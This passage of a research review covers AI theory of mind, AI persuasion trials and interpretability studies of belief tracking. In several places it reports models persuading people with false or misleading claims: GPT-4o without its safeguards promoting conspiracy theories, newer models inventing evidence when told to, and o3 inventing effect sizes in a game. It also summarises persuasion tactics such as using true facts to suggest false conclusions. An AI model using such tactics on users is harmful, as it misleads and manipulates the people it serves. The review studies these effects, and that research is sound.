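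Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern for o1-preview, which won 78 per cent of REVEALED games. Its success rate in HIDDEN games is unclear because they report it inconsistently. They put it 11 points below the human rate, which implies 18 per cent, but also 68 points below the model's own REVEALED rate, which implies 10 per cent, and elsewhere they give it as 20 per cent. They report no significant difference from the 10 per cent benchmark, although a rate of 18 or 20 per cent over 200 games would normally count as clearly better. The evidence that reasoning models do no better than chance is therefore stronger for o3 than for o1-preview.

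DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70 per cent of REVEALED games. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, which aren't reasoning models, won 20 per cent or less. In HIDDEN games, all four models did about as well as o1-preview. Long reasoning evidently helps a model work out which facts to disclose, but it didn't lead these models to find out what they needed to know.

In HIDDEN games, none of the people had won after one message, but 20 per cent had won after three and 29 per cent after eight. The models won about as often with one message as with eight. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, while people disclosed 0.5 and asked more questions.

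### Three conversations

In one transcript of a HIDDEN game about education, a successful participant first asked the listener "what are you choosing" and then "what do you like and dislike". The listener preferred proposal C and disliked all three things at stake, including economic competitiveness. The participant told it that C would increase economic competitiveness and A would reduce it, and the listener switched to A. Most people would take that argument as a reason to choose C, so a persuader with a stock argument wouldn't have used it.

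In the first study, o1-preview also won a game against a listener that disliked everything at stake, but only by accident. It was arguing for proposal A and conceded that the rival proposal C would raise public trust. It then said it understood how important public trust was to the listener, and that A's benefits might make up for the loss. But the listener disliked public trust, so the concession turned it against C. o1-preview didn't ask what the listener valued until its seventh message, after it had won.

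In the third conversation, described in part earlier, o3 praised its proposal three times before checking what the listener valued. After its fifth message, it received the stock reply, an offer to answer questions. o3 then asked how the listener felt about safety, but in the same message it disclosed how all three proposals affected safety. By its last message, it had learned that the listener disliked all three things.

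In that last message, o3 scored each proposal, correctly counting every increase against it and every decrease in its favour. To make its own proposal win, o3 invented sizes for the effects, making the change in safety more than three times as large as the others. But the listener ignores size, and the seven of nine facts that o3 had already disclosed were enough to put a rival proposal ahead. So o3 could work out how a listener with unusual values would judge the proposals, but did so only after disclosing the facts it should have withheld.

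### Is o3's theory of mind associative?

Moore and colleagues interpret o3's theory of mind as associative partly because of how it played. They describe people's disclosures as surgical and o3's as scattershot, since in HIDDEN games o3 disclosed twice as many facts as people did after asking fewer questions. They also argue that a persuader can win REVEALED games by association, because it only has to match the facts to the listener's preferences.

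REVEALED games have an easy solution. Since the listener adds up the effects of the facts, a persuader can go through the missing facts one at a time. It should disclose a fact if, by the listener's values, the fact counts for the persuader's proposal or against a rival, and otherwise leave it out. This gives its proposal the largest possible lead over both rivals, so if any selection of true facts will work, this one will. The persuader never has to imagine and compare the listener's reactions to different messages.

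Still, this method is more than an association between cues and messages, because the listener's values and the missing facts changed from game to game. A persuader has to represent what the listener knows separately from what it values, and combine the two to see which way each fact will push the listener's choice. o3 won about two thirds of its games against listeners with varied values, which is fairly good evidence that it can do the reasoning a causal model of this listener calls for, at least when it can see the listener's knowledge and values.

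o3 may only have been solving an arithmetic puzzle. The listener's likes and dislikes are plus and minus signs, and a system could learn to add them up without connecting them to anything people want. If so, o3 might do much worse with a listener whose desires were vague or conflicting, or depended on what other people wanted. The HIDDEN games use the same listener and the same sums, so if the game is too artificial for o3's success to be evidence about its grasp of minds, its failure in the HIDDEN games is weak evidence too.

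o3's play in HIDDEN games doesn't look particularly associative. An associative persuader responds to cues from its listener, whereas o3 opened the losing conversation with a pitch that it could have given to anyone, like a generic persuader. Its behaviour across the two conditions is closest to that of a system that can reason about a listener's beliefs and desires when it has them, but doesn't go and get them.

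The counts of questions and disclosures also support the associative reading less than Moore and colleagues suggest. They write that o3's behaviour changed less between conditions than people's did, which is true of questions but not of disclosures. People asked 2.7 fewer questions per game when they knew the listener's mind, and o3 asked 1.4 fewer. But o3 also disclosed 1.3 fewer facts, while people disclosed about the same number in both conditions.

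People also asked 3.4 questions per game even when the listener's knowledge and values were shown on the screen. Some of these questions were probably useful, such as asking which proposal the listener now preferred in order to check whether a disclosure had worked. Others seem to have been asked out of habit. Moore and colleagues suggest that asking may be a good strategy with real people even though it brings no obvious benefit here. If so, people may also ask questions in HIDDEN games partly out of habit, which would make their questions weaker evidence of a causal model than they first appear.

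### Why people did no better when told

People did no better in REVEALED games than in HIDDEN ones, which is the most awkward result for the authors' interpretation. The first study predicted that they would do better. They did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Because of an error, the researchers also had to rerun the REVEALED games later, so the two sets took place at different times.

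The second study made this result part of its test. Moore and colleagues wrote that an agent relying on a planning theory of mind should do well in HIDDEN games and benefit little from having the listener's mind revealed. It is hard to see why the benefit should be small. A persuader with a causal model still has to find out what the listener knows and values, and may run out of messages or ask the wrong thing. If someone gives it the answers, it should do at least as well as before, and usually better. A small benefit makes sense only for a persuader that already gets the answers nearly every time, but people asked about everything the listener knew and valued in only about 40 per cent of games.

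So something other than theory of mind was probably holding people back. The game requires a persuader to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't fully read or understand the instructions. Some participants won every game they played, a few caught on after losing the first, and others never won.

A low score in MindGames is not enough to show that o3 lacks a causal theory of mind. Some human participants never won, and they presumably reason about other people's mental states in daily life. o3 differs from most people in the kind of mistake it makes. It is much better than they are at selecting facts when it is told the listener's mental states, but much worse at finding out what those states are.

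### Getting o1-preview to ask

In their first study, Moore and colleagues tried four changes to the HIDDEN game to find out why models failed. They ran each model on only 20 games per change.

- In one version, the persuader dealt with an automated system that had to approve experiments with rare metals, and the instructions avoided words such as "think" and "believe".
- Another added a hint that the persuader might ask what the other player knew and valued.
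- A third gave the persuader the transcript of a successful game, in which someone asked about the listener's mind and then disclosed only the necessary facts.
- The last replaced free conversation with a form. On each turn the persuader could ask what the listener valued, what it knew or which proposal it preferred, and could disclose facts. It could do any or all of these at once.

The hint didn't help, but o1-preview won 60 per cent of its games with the transcript and 80 per cent with the form. This part of the paper gives its usual rate as 20 per cent. There were few games, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent with the transcript and from 58 to 92 per cent with the form, but both ranges are well above 20 per cent.

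With the form, o1-preview did about as well as it had in REVEALED games. Nobody had retrained it, so it must already have been able to ask for the information, keep track of the answers and choose the right facts. One would expect these results if o1-preview had a causal model of the listener but did not normally use it.

However, the transcript and the form also helped the model. A persuader can follow the recipe "ask about everything, then disclose whatever helps" without working out why it should ask. Moore and colleagues hold that the ability to ask the right questions is essential to theory of mind, because it implies an accurate model of the other person. On this view, a system that asks only when a form lists the possible questions lacks part of a theory of mind.

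That argument seems too strong. Realising that one needs more information before acting is a general skill. Doctors use it when they order blood tests, and mechanics use it when they look under the bonnet. A system could be bad at this in every domain and still understand how beliefs and desires lead to choices. It wouldn't have a good planning theory of mind, because that requires using the understanding in an interaction, but its causal theory of mind could still be intact.

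o1-preview asked for all the relevant information more often in all four versions, including the one with the rare metals, which had no other mind in it. Perhaps the instruction to convince another player triggered a habit of making a pitch, and an approval system didn't. The largest increases came with the transcript and the form, and the form left no room for a pitch. The form also took GPT-4o out of the game because there was no free text to interpret, so some of the improvement may reflect fewer misunderstandings.

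Models that don't reason at length failed in a different way. The changes led them to ask about everything the listener knew and valued, in some cases in every game, but they won no more often than before. As in REVEALED games, they had the information but couldn't use it. For GPT-4o, this agrees with the finding by Muchovej and colleagues that its predictions about people are inconsistent with its inferences from their behaviour. An unused causal model is therefore a plausible explanation for o1-preview's failures but a poor one for GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-R1 falls between them, since only the form improved its results.

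### Planning, memory and an unhelpful listener

Besides weak planning and poor tracking of what the listener knows, Moore and colleagues name three other possible causes of o3's results: limited working memory, a listener that doesn't behave like a normal conversation partner, and mistakes by GPT-4o in labelling messages.

Limited memory is an unlikely explanation. In REVEALED games, o3 had to handle the same nine facts along with everything the listener knew and valued, and it won 65 per cent of them. In HIDDEN games, the listener's answers stayed in the conversation, where o3 could reread them.

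GPT-4o mislabelled messages often enough to affect individual games. Moore and colleagues had a person check 74 messages from across their experiments. GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something and 3 of the 17 that asked something. A persuader could therefore say the right thing and get no reaction. However, GPT-4o also labelled the messages in REVEALED games, where o3 did well. Missed questions would do more harm in HIDDEN games, but GPT-4o missed too few to explain a drop from 65 to 6 per cent.

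Poor planning is a better explanation. To win a HIDDEN game reliably, a persuader has to ask something first, and a system that picks each message for its immediate effect won't do that. It would open with its best arguments, as o3 did, and might reveal a fact that loses the game before learning what the listener values. Researchers could test whether the problem is planning or theory of mind by running the rare-metals version at full size. If o3 also failed to ask an approval system for the information it needed, its failure with the listener would not be evidence about theory of mind in particular.

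The listener's silence may also have contributed. People who disagree with an argument usually say so and explain why. A model trained on human conversation could have learned to make a case and wait for objections, which works well with people but badly with a program that never objects. The stock reply invites questions, but the program sends it only when GPT-4o finds no facts or questions in the persuader's message, and o3 filled most of its messages with facts. If this explanation is right, o3 should do much better with listeners who talk freely. When Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people, o3 persuaded them at least as often as human persuaders did.

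Researchers could distinguish a missing causal model from an unused one more directly by stopping a HIDDEN game partway through and questioning the persuader. They could ask what it still needs to know about the listener, and what the listener would choose if it learned a particular fact and had particular values. A persuader that answered both questions correctly and then went back to its pitch would have a causal model it wasn't using. If the persuader got the second question wrong for listeners with unusual values, the associative reading would be much more convincing.

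The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025 and is the newest model in either study. GPT-5 has since outdone people at planting false beliefs without talking, in experiments by Slater and colleagues, so newer models may not share o3's failure to ask before it argues. Moore and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with access to a current model could run the same 200 games.

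## What makes AI persuasive in large trials

In the MindGames experiments, when o3 had to find out the listener's mental state for itself, it disclosed about twice as many facts per game as people did. This usually lost it the game when the listener was scripted, but giving many facts seems to work better on real people. In persuasion trials run since late 2024 with thousands of participants, the AI systems that produced the most facts have generally been the most persuasive. If the same approach works on nearly everyone, a persuader has little need to model each listener.

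### How much there is to gain from tailoring

Suppose a council wants residents to support a new tram line. Half of them care most about the cost of travel and half about clean air. The council has one leaflet about fares and another about air quality. It could send everyone the leaflet that does better overall, or send each resident the one that works better on people like them. The gain from tailoring is the difference in average success between these two policies. If $p_i(m)$ is the chance that message $m$ persuades listener $i$, and there are $N$ listeners, it is

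$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m p_i(m) \;-\; \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(m).$$

The table works this out for two towns, with invented numbers.

| Share of residents persuaded | Cost-minded half | Air-minded half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown, fares leaflet for all | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Northtown, air leaflet for all | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Northtown, better leaflet for each | 60% | 60% | 60% |
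| Southtown, fares leaflet for all | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Southtown, air leaflet for all | 50% | 57% | 53.5% |
| Southtown, better leaflet for each | 60% | 57% | 58.5% |

Tailoring gains 10 points in Northtown but only 1 in Southtown, although in both towns each group responds best to the leaflet about its own concern. In the earlier example of a listener who was equally likely to like or dislike all three things at stake, tailoring gained 50 points, because no single message worked in both cases. Tailoring may matter far more in games like MindGames than in ordinary persuasion.

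The gain also shrinks if the council has to guess which group a resident belongs to. If it guesses right three times in four, tailoring gains 5 points in Northtown but does half a point worse in Southtown than sending everyone the fares leaflet, because cost-minded residents respond much worse to the other leaflet. The council would have to guess right more than five times in six for tailoring to do better in Southtown.

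### How little personal information added

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of tailoring by AI. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked by text with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

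Some of the models had personal information about the participant. In one version, the prompt included the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In another, the researchers trained the persuader on conversations labelled with participants' attitudes and details such as age, gender and party. In a third, a separate model used all this information to choose between possible replies. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and it never added more than 1 point.

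The 0.43 points measure only what a model gains from having personal information in advance. A model without that information could still tailor its replies to what participants said. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved participants' views by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them another 2.9. Part of that difference may come from responding to the individual, but a conversation lasting several minutes also has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message.

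The models may also have failed to use the information they were given, as the untrained persuaders did in Han and colleagues' experiments. This is less likely for the version that learned to choose replies using personal information, but a model had written all of its options in response to the same prompt, which limited how much they could differ. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results as support for theories that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment measured the gain the models achieved, which could be less than $G$.

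They also compared eight styles of persuasion. The most effective style told the model to give facts and evidence, and moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers) did worse than the basic instruction, although they seem to demand more understanding of the listener. Either the models used these two styles badly or the styles matter less than facts in a short political conversation.

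Models were generally more persuasive in conditions where they made more checkable claims. Each extra claim per conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models that had been through their developers' own training.

### Debates and donations

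Personal details seemed to help more in a smaller experiment by Salvi and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had sociodemographic information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 per cent of pairs where the two weren't equally persuasive. This corresponds to 81 per cent higher odds of the participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than with a human opponent.

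*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that when GPT-4 had no personal details, its odds were 21 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same conversion, GPT-4 would have come out ahead in about 55 per cent of unequal pairs. Human debaters gained nothing from having the details.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details shows the effect of tailoring. Dividing the odds with the details by the odds without them gives an improvement of about 50 per cent. But each condition had only 150 debates, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true improvement could be anywhere from about zero to more than 100 per cent. So Salvi and colleagues' result doesn't clearly conflict with the small effect in the much larger study.

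Personal details may also add more when the generic message is weak. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that large studies have found little benefit from targeting individuals over strong generic prompts. Studies that do find a benefit often use single messages, which give the listener no chance to reply. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages about exercise, the environment and giving to charity influenced people more than generic ones.

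A 2026 trial of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, also included appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person. These did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one. One would expect this pattern in a place like Southtown, where fitting the message to the listener helps a little, but less than getting the listener wrong hurts.

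### Tailoring without a causal model

Even a large gain from tailoring would not show that a persuader had a causal model of its listeners. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues includes a persuader very close to the associative one defined earlier. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move the participant's opinion the most.

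Hackenburg and colleagues report that this method raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from roughly 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the small and large Llama models, the method added 2.3 points. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim these would explain only about 0.35 points of the gain. The method must have selected for something else, perhaps replies that suited the individual listener.

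To make its predictions, the system only had to learn which replies were associated with changes of opinion in similar conversations. The trained model began as GPT-4o, so it might still contain a causal model of people, but its success at choosing replies doesn't show whether it does.

Some tailoring involves hardly any understanding of the listener. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a distinction between three kinds of tailoring: signalling that a message was made specially for the reader, telling the reader something about themselves, and addressing whatever determines the behaviour in question. A fundraising letter that mentions the reader's home town is an example of the first kind, and writing it requires only a mailing list.

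A trial could give better evidence if it included people with unusual reasons for their views. Most supporters of nuclear power would be pleased to hear that it is cheap. But suppose one supporter favors it because she thinks it will make electricity expensive and force people to use less. A persuader trying to keep her support should not mention the low cost, even though that argument works on nearly everyone else. Participants in the 2025 study wrote down their reasons, so researchers could look for people like her and check whether models given those reasons adapted their arguments.

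The tiny benefit from personal information also isn't evidence that language models lack a causal theory of mind. If nearly everyone responds to the same message, even a perfect judge of other minds would send that message. These listeners are like the ordinary listener in the earlier table of likelihood ratios, whose change of mind was almost no evidence of how the persuader worked.

### AI against champion debaters

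In later experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed them to rely on information when discussing the political topics.

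The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved listeners, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. The figure for AI is calculated by adding its reported lead over each group to that group's own effect, leaving out the coached debaters. The experiment with the coached debaters gives a separate estimate of about 13.8 for the AI.

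| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| People recruited at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their old conversations, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

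Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

If the AI had won by understanding its listeners better, it should have kept some of its lead when it used the same number of words as the debaters. Knowing which argument will work on a particular person ought to matter more when there is room for only a few arguments. The debaters presumably thought about what their listeners believed and wanted. Since the AI tied with them, it may have modelled its listeners about as well as they did, or such modelling may make little difference in these conversations.

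One result supports the second explanation. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. The evidence is weak because the persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

Shorter messages also leave less room for other ways of persuading. Listeners rated the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower on its arguments and about 7 points lower on how understood they felt. It isn't clear how much feeling understood helps persuade people. In experiments described in *Sensed but Not Told*, a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but didn't consistently change how much they donated.

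Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After taking this number into account, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. Groups that make more claims may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that making more claims causes greater persuasion.

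Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why more claims might persuade. Each may add a little, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possibility is that a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to hit on one that this particular listener finds convincing, which would make quantity a substitute for understanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each claim has a 5 per cent chance of convincing the listener, and that one convincing claim is enough. The chance of success with $n$ claims is

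$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is 46 per cent for 12 claims and 85 per cent for 37. A persuader who understood the listener well enough to double each claim's chance would still reach only 72 per cent with 12 claims. The fast persuader would win without knowing which claim had worked or why.

This calculation assumes that no claim hurts the persuader's case, although some facts do in MindGames. If people in political conversations mostly ignore arguments that don't appeal to them, that would explain how the same habit could fail with a scripted listener and succeed with people.

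The AI also did better than people at raising small sums of real money. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and here they had to type. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI on donations, so they can't say whether its speed explains this result too.

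### Facts, true and false

A persuader who relies on the quantity of claims needs many of them, but they don't all have to be true. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the claims. It rated 81 per cent of them as accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 to 62 per cent with the prompt to give facts and evidence, which was also the prompt that made it most persuasive.

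The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to provide information. Listeners don't seem to notice the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had lied.

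Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how persuasive AI is when the position it argues for is false. They asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then talked with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

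A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. But arguing against the theory moved 16 per cent of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguing in favour. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting point.

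Trust in generative AI also rose slightly more after conversations promoting the theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after conversations debunking it (0.37 points). Participants rated the misleading AI as more cooperative and its arguments as stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants already half believed the theory, so the debunking AI had to contradict them. If so, a chatbot can earn people's trust by agreeing with them, without any special insight into their minds.

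In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by 4.6 points when promoting a theory, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary version, but debunked theories about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it didn't promote the theory, and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it kept about 64 per cent of its usual effect, often by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

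This result fits the finding that lying didn't help the Llama model. Most political questions have plenty of true facts on either side, so a persuader doesn't need to invent any. Someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory has far fewer true facts to use, so forbidding them to make up claims removes much of their case.

Models also differed in whether they argued the side they were assigned. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

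The AI could move some participants much further than others. The estimated gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. A persuader could use these differences to choose whom to approach but not what to say, so they don't imply a large gain from tailoring.

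### Effects outside the study

Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation. In the experiments with debaters, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, but they had already signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life.

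The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments, the researchers questioned listeners again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Listeners in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the amount they gave showed no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

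According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports don't show that it works. Voters can ignore the messages, and many will already have firm views or hear from the other side. It is less certain that people would dismiss arguments they knew came from AI, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

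Suppose a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to complete a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiments, and 1.9 points of the effect remain on election day. Average opinion among all voters would then shift by about a tenth of a point. If voters' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple trial comparing voters the campaign contacted with voters it didn't would need about a million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this shift. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

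## What the inside of a model shows

When Moore and colleagues ran MindGames with people as listeners, who chose by their own values, o3 persuaded them more often than human persuaders did, although the difference was statistically clear only in the REVEALED condition. In HIDDEN games, o3 asked an average of 0.6 questions about what the listener knew or valued, while human persuaders asked 1.3. Moore and colleagues suggest two ways o3 could have persuaded people without a causal model. Training may have taught it that giving a lot of information earns reward, or it may have retrieved arguments that usually accompany the topic. But a persuader that had correctly worked out that most people welcome facts could have sent the same messages.

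Changing the instructions helped o1-preview a lot, and such changes can reveal an ability that a model wasn't using. But to find out what the model computes when it picks a message, researchers have to look inside it.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model converts each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, then updates these lists in a series of layers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model that Meta lets anyone download, has 80 layers. Each layer can copy information from earlier fragments to later ones. The numbers at any stage are called activations, and researchers can record or alter them in any model they can download.

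A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from recorded activations. To see whether a persuader's activations $h$ contain its listener's attitude to safety, researchers could fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{she likes safety} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the formula works on new conversations, one can read her attitude from the activations. The persuader might still make no use of it. A diner could read the day's menu from the stains on a cook's apron, but giving the cook a clean apron wouldn't change the soup.

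An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on one text, replace some of its activations with those it produced on another text, and let it finish. If the output changes in the way they predicted, the replaced activations were helping to produce it. Researchers can also add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push them in a chosen direction, such as from "likes safety" towards "dislikes safety".

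Probe scores are also hard to interpret because the text may give the answer away. If a listener complains about regulation, a program that counts words could guess her attitude. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score $R$ with a floor $F$, the score that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling $K$, the best score that the whole input allows:

$$U = \frac{R - F}{K - F}.$$

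Suppose a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.7. If word counts alone score 0.5, the probe achieves half of the possible improvement over them. If word counts also score 0.6, the probe adds nothing, and its score is no evidence that the model inferred anything.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found a large gap between what a probe can read inside a model and what affects the model's output. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations in which two people plan a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never mentioned their credentials, so each speaker had to infer the other's expertise. Just before the model wrote its next turn, a probe at layer 8 identified the partner's level 79 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and predictions from surface features of the text were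 right 32 per cent of the time. By layer 40, the probe did little better than guessing.

They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their activations to the activations of one conversation. They measured the effect near the output, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the same result as in the other conversation). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe worked best, and 0.86 at layer 36.

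The second figure does not isolate the effect of expertise. Adding the difference between two sets of activations to the first set gives the second set, so the researchers transplanted every difference between the conversations at that point, not only expertise. The first figure is better evidence. Even a complete transplant did almost nothing at layer 8, presumably because later layers could still use the partner's words elsewhere in the conversation. A probe at that layer would have been misleading about what was driving the reply.

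### How Llama keeps track of Carla's cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a language model handles beliefs, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories with two characters. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to complete the answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" If the question is about something a character doesn't know, the right answer is "unknown". In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the model was right 95.7 per cent of the time when the story didn't mention whether the characters could see each other, and 99 per cent when it did. They studied only the stories for which the model answered correctly.

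The mechanism they found works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half pinned to the coat and the other used to get it back. Llama numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so Bob is the first character and Carla the second. While processing the story, the model attaches the numbers for Carla, the cup and the second drink to the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their numbers to the end of the text, where the answer will go. It then finds the answer in two steps, which the researchers call lookbacks. It first matches the numbers for Carla and the cup to retrieve "second drink", then uses "second drink" to retrieve "coffee".

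To test the second step, the researchers used another story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, and the answer is "tea". They copied the activations at the last character before the answer from this story into the first one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations evidently contained the drink itself by then.

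Copying the activations from between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations contain only a position. The right position in the second story is "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. This result is hard to explain without something like the two-step mechanism, because simply associating Carla with coffee would not lead a model to answer "beer".

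Other interventions tested the ticket numbers. Between layers 33 and 38, the researchers exchanged the numbers attached to the two drinks, and the model again answered "beer". Between layers 20 and 34, they also changed the numbers at the words for the characters and containers. This alone did not change the answer, because both halves of each ticket changed together and still matched. When they kept the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one half changed, the model answered with the other drink.

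Some stories also state who can see whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla but she can't observe him. Bob then knows what is in Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character couldn't see the other and replaced the activations at the sentence stating this with activations from a story in which they could. Between layers 10 and 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. From layer 31 on, replacing the activations at the question and answer instead had the same effect. In the layers between, they had to replace both. They concluded that the model retrieves information about the observed character during those layers, in a third lookback. The information is probably that character's number, though stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

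These interventions are strong evidence that Llama has a systematic method for these stories. The method uses positions rather than particular names or drinks. Changing who can see whom also changes the belief Llama attributes to a character, as a causal account requires. The researchers report similar results for two other models and a second collection of stories.

However, much of the method would also work for questions that don't involve minds, such as which drink is in which cup. Each container in these stories is filled only once, so a character may not know what is in it but can't be mistaken about it. The text also states who can see whom, whereas GPT-3.5 failed with Ullman's transparent bag because it had to infer what a character could see. No character in the stories wants anything or acts on a belief. Prakash and colleagues have found one part of a causal theory of mind in the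 model, which works out what a character believes from what the character can see.

### From a character to the person in the conversation

Unlike a model reading about Carla, a model trying to persuade someone isn't told what its listener has seen. It has to infer what the listener believes and wants from remarks that may be vague or insincere, and revise those inferences as the listener talks. It also has to use them without being asked about the listener. A model could therefore have a good method for characters in stories but no comparable method for the person it is talking to.

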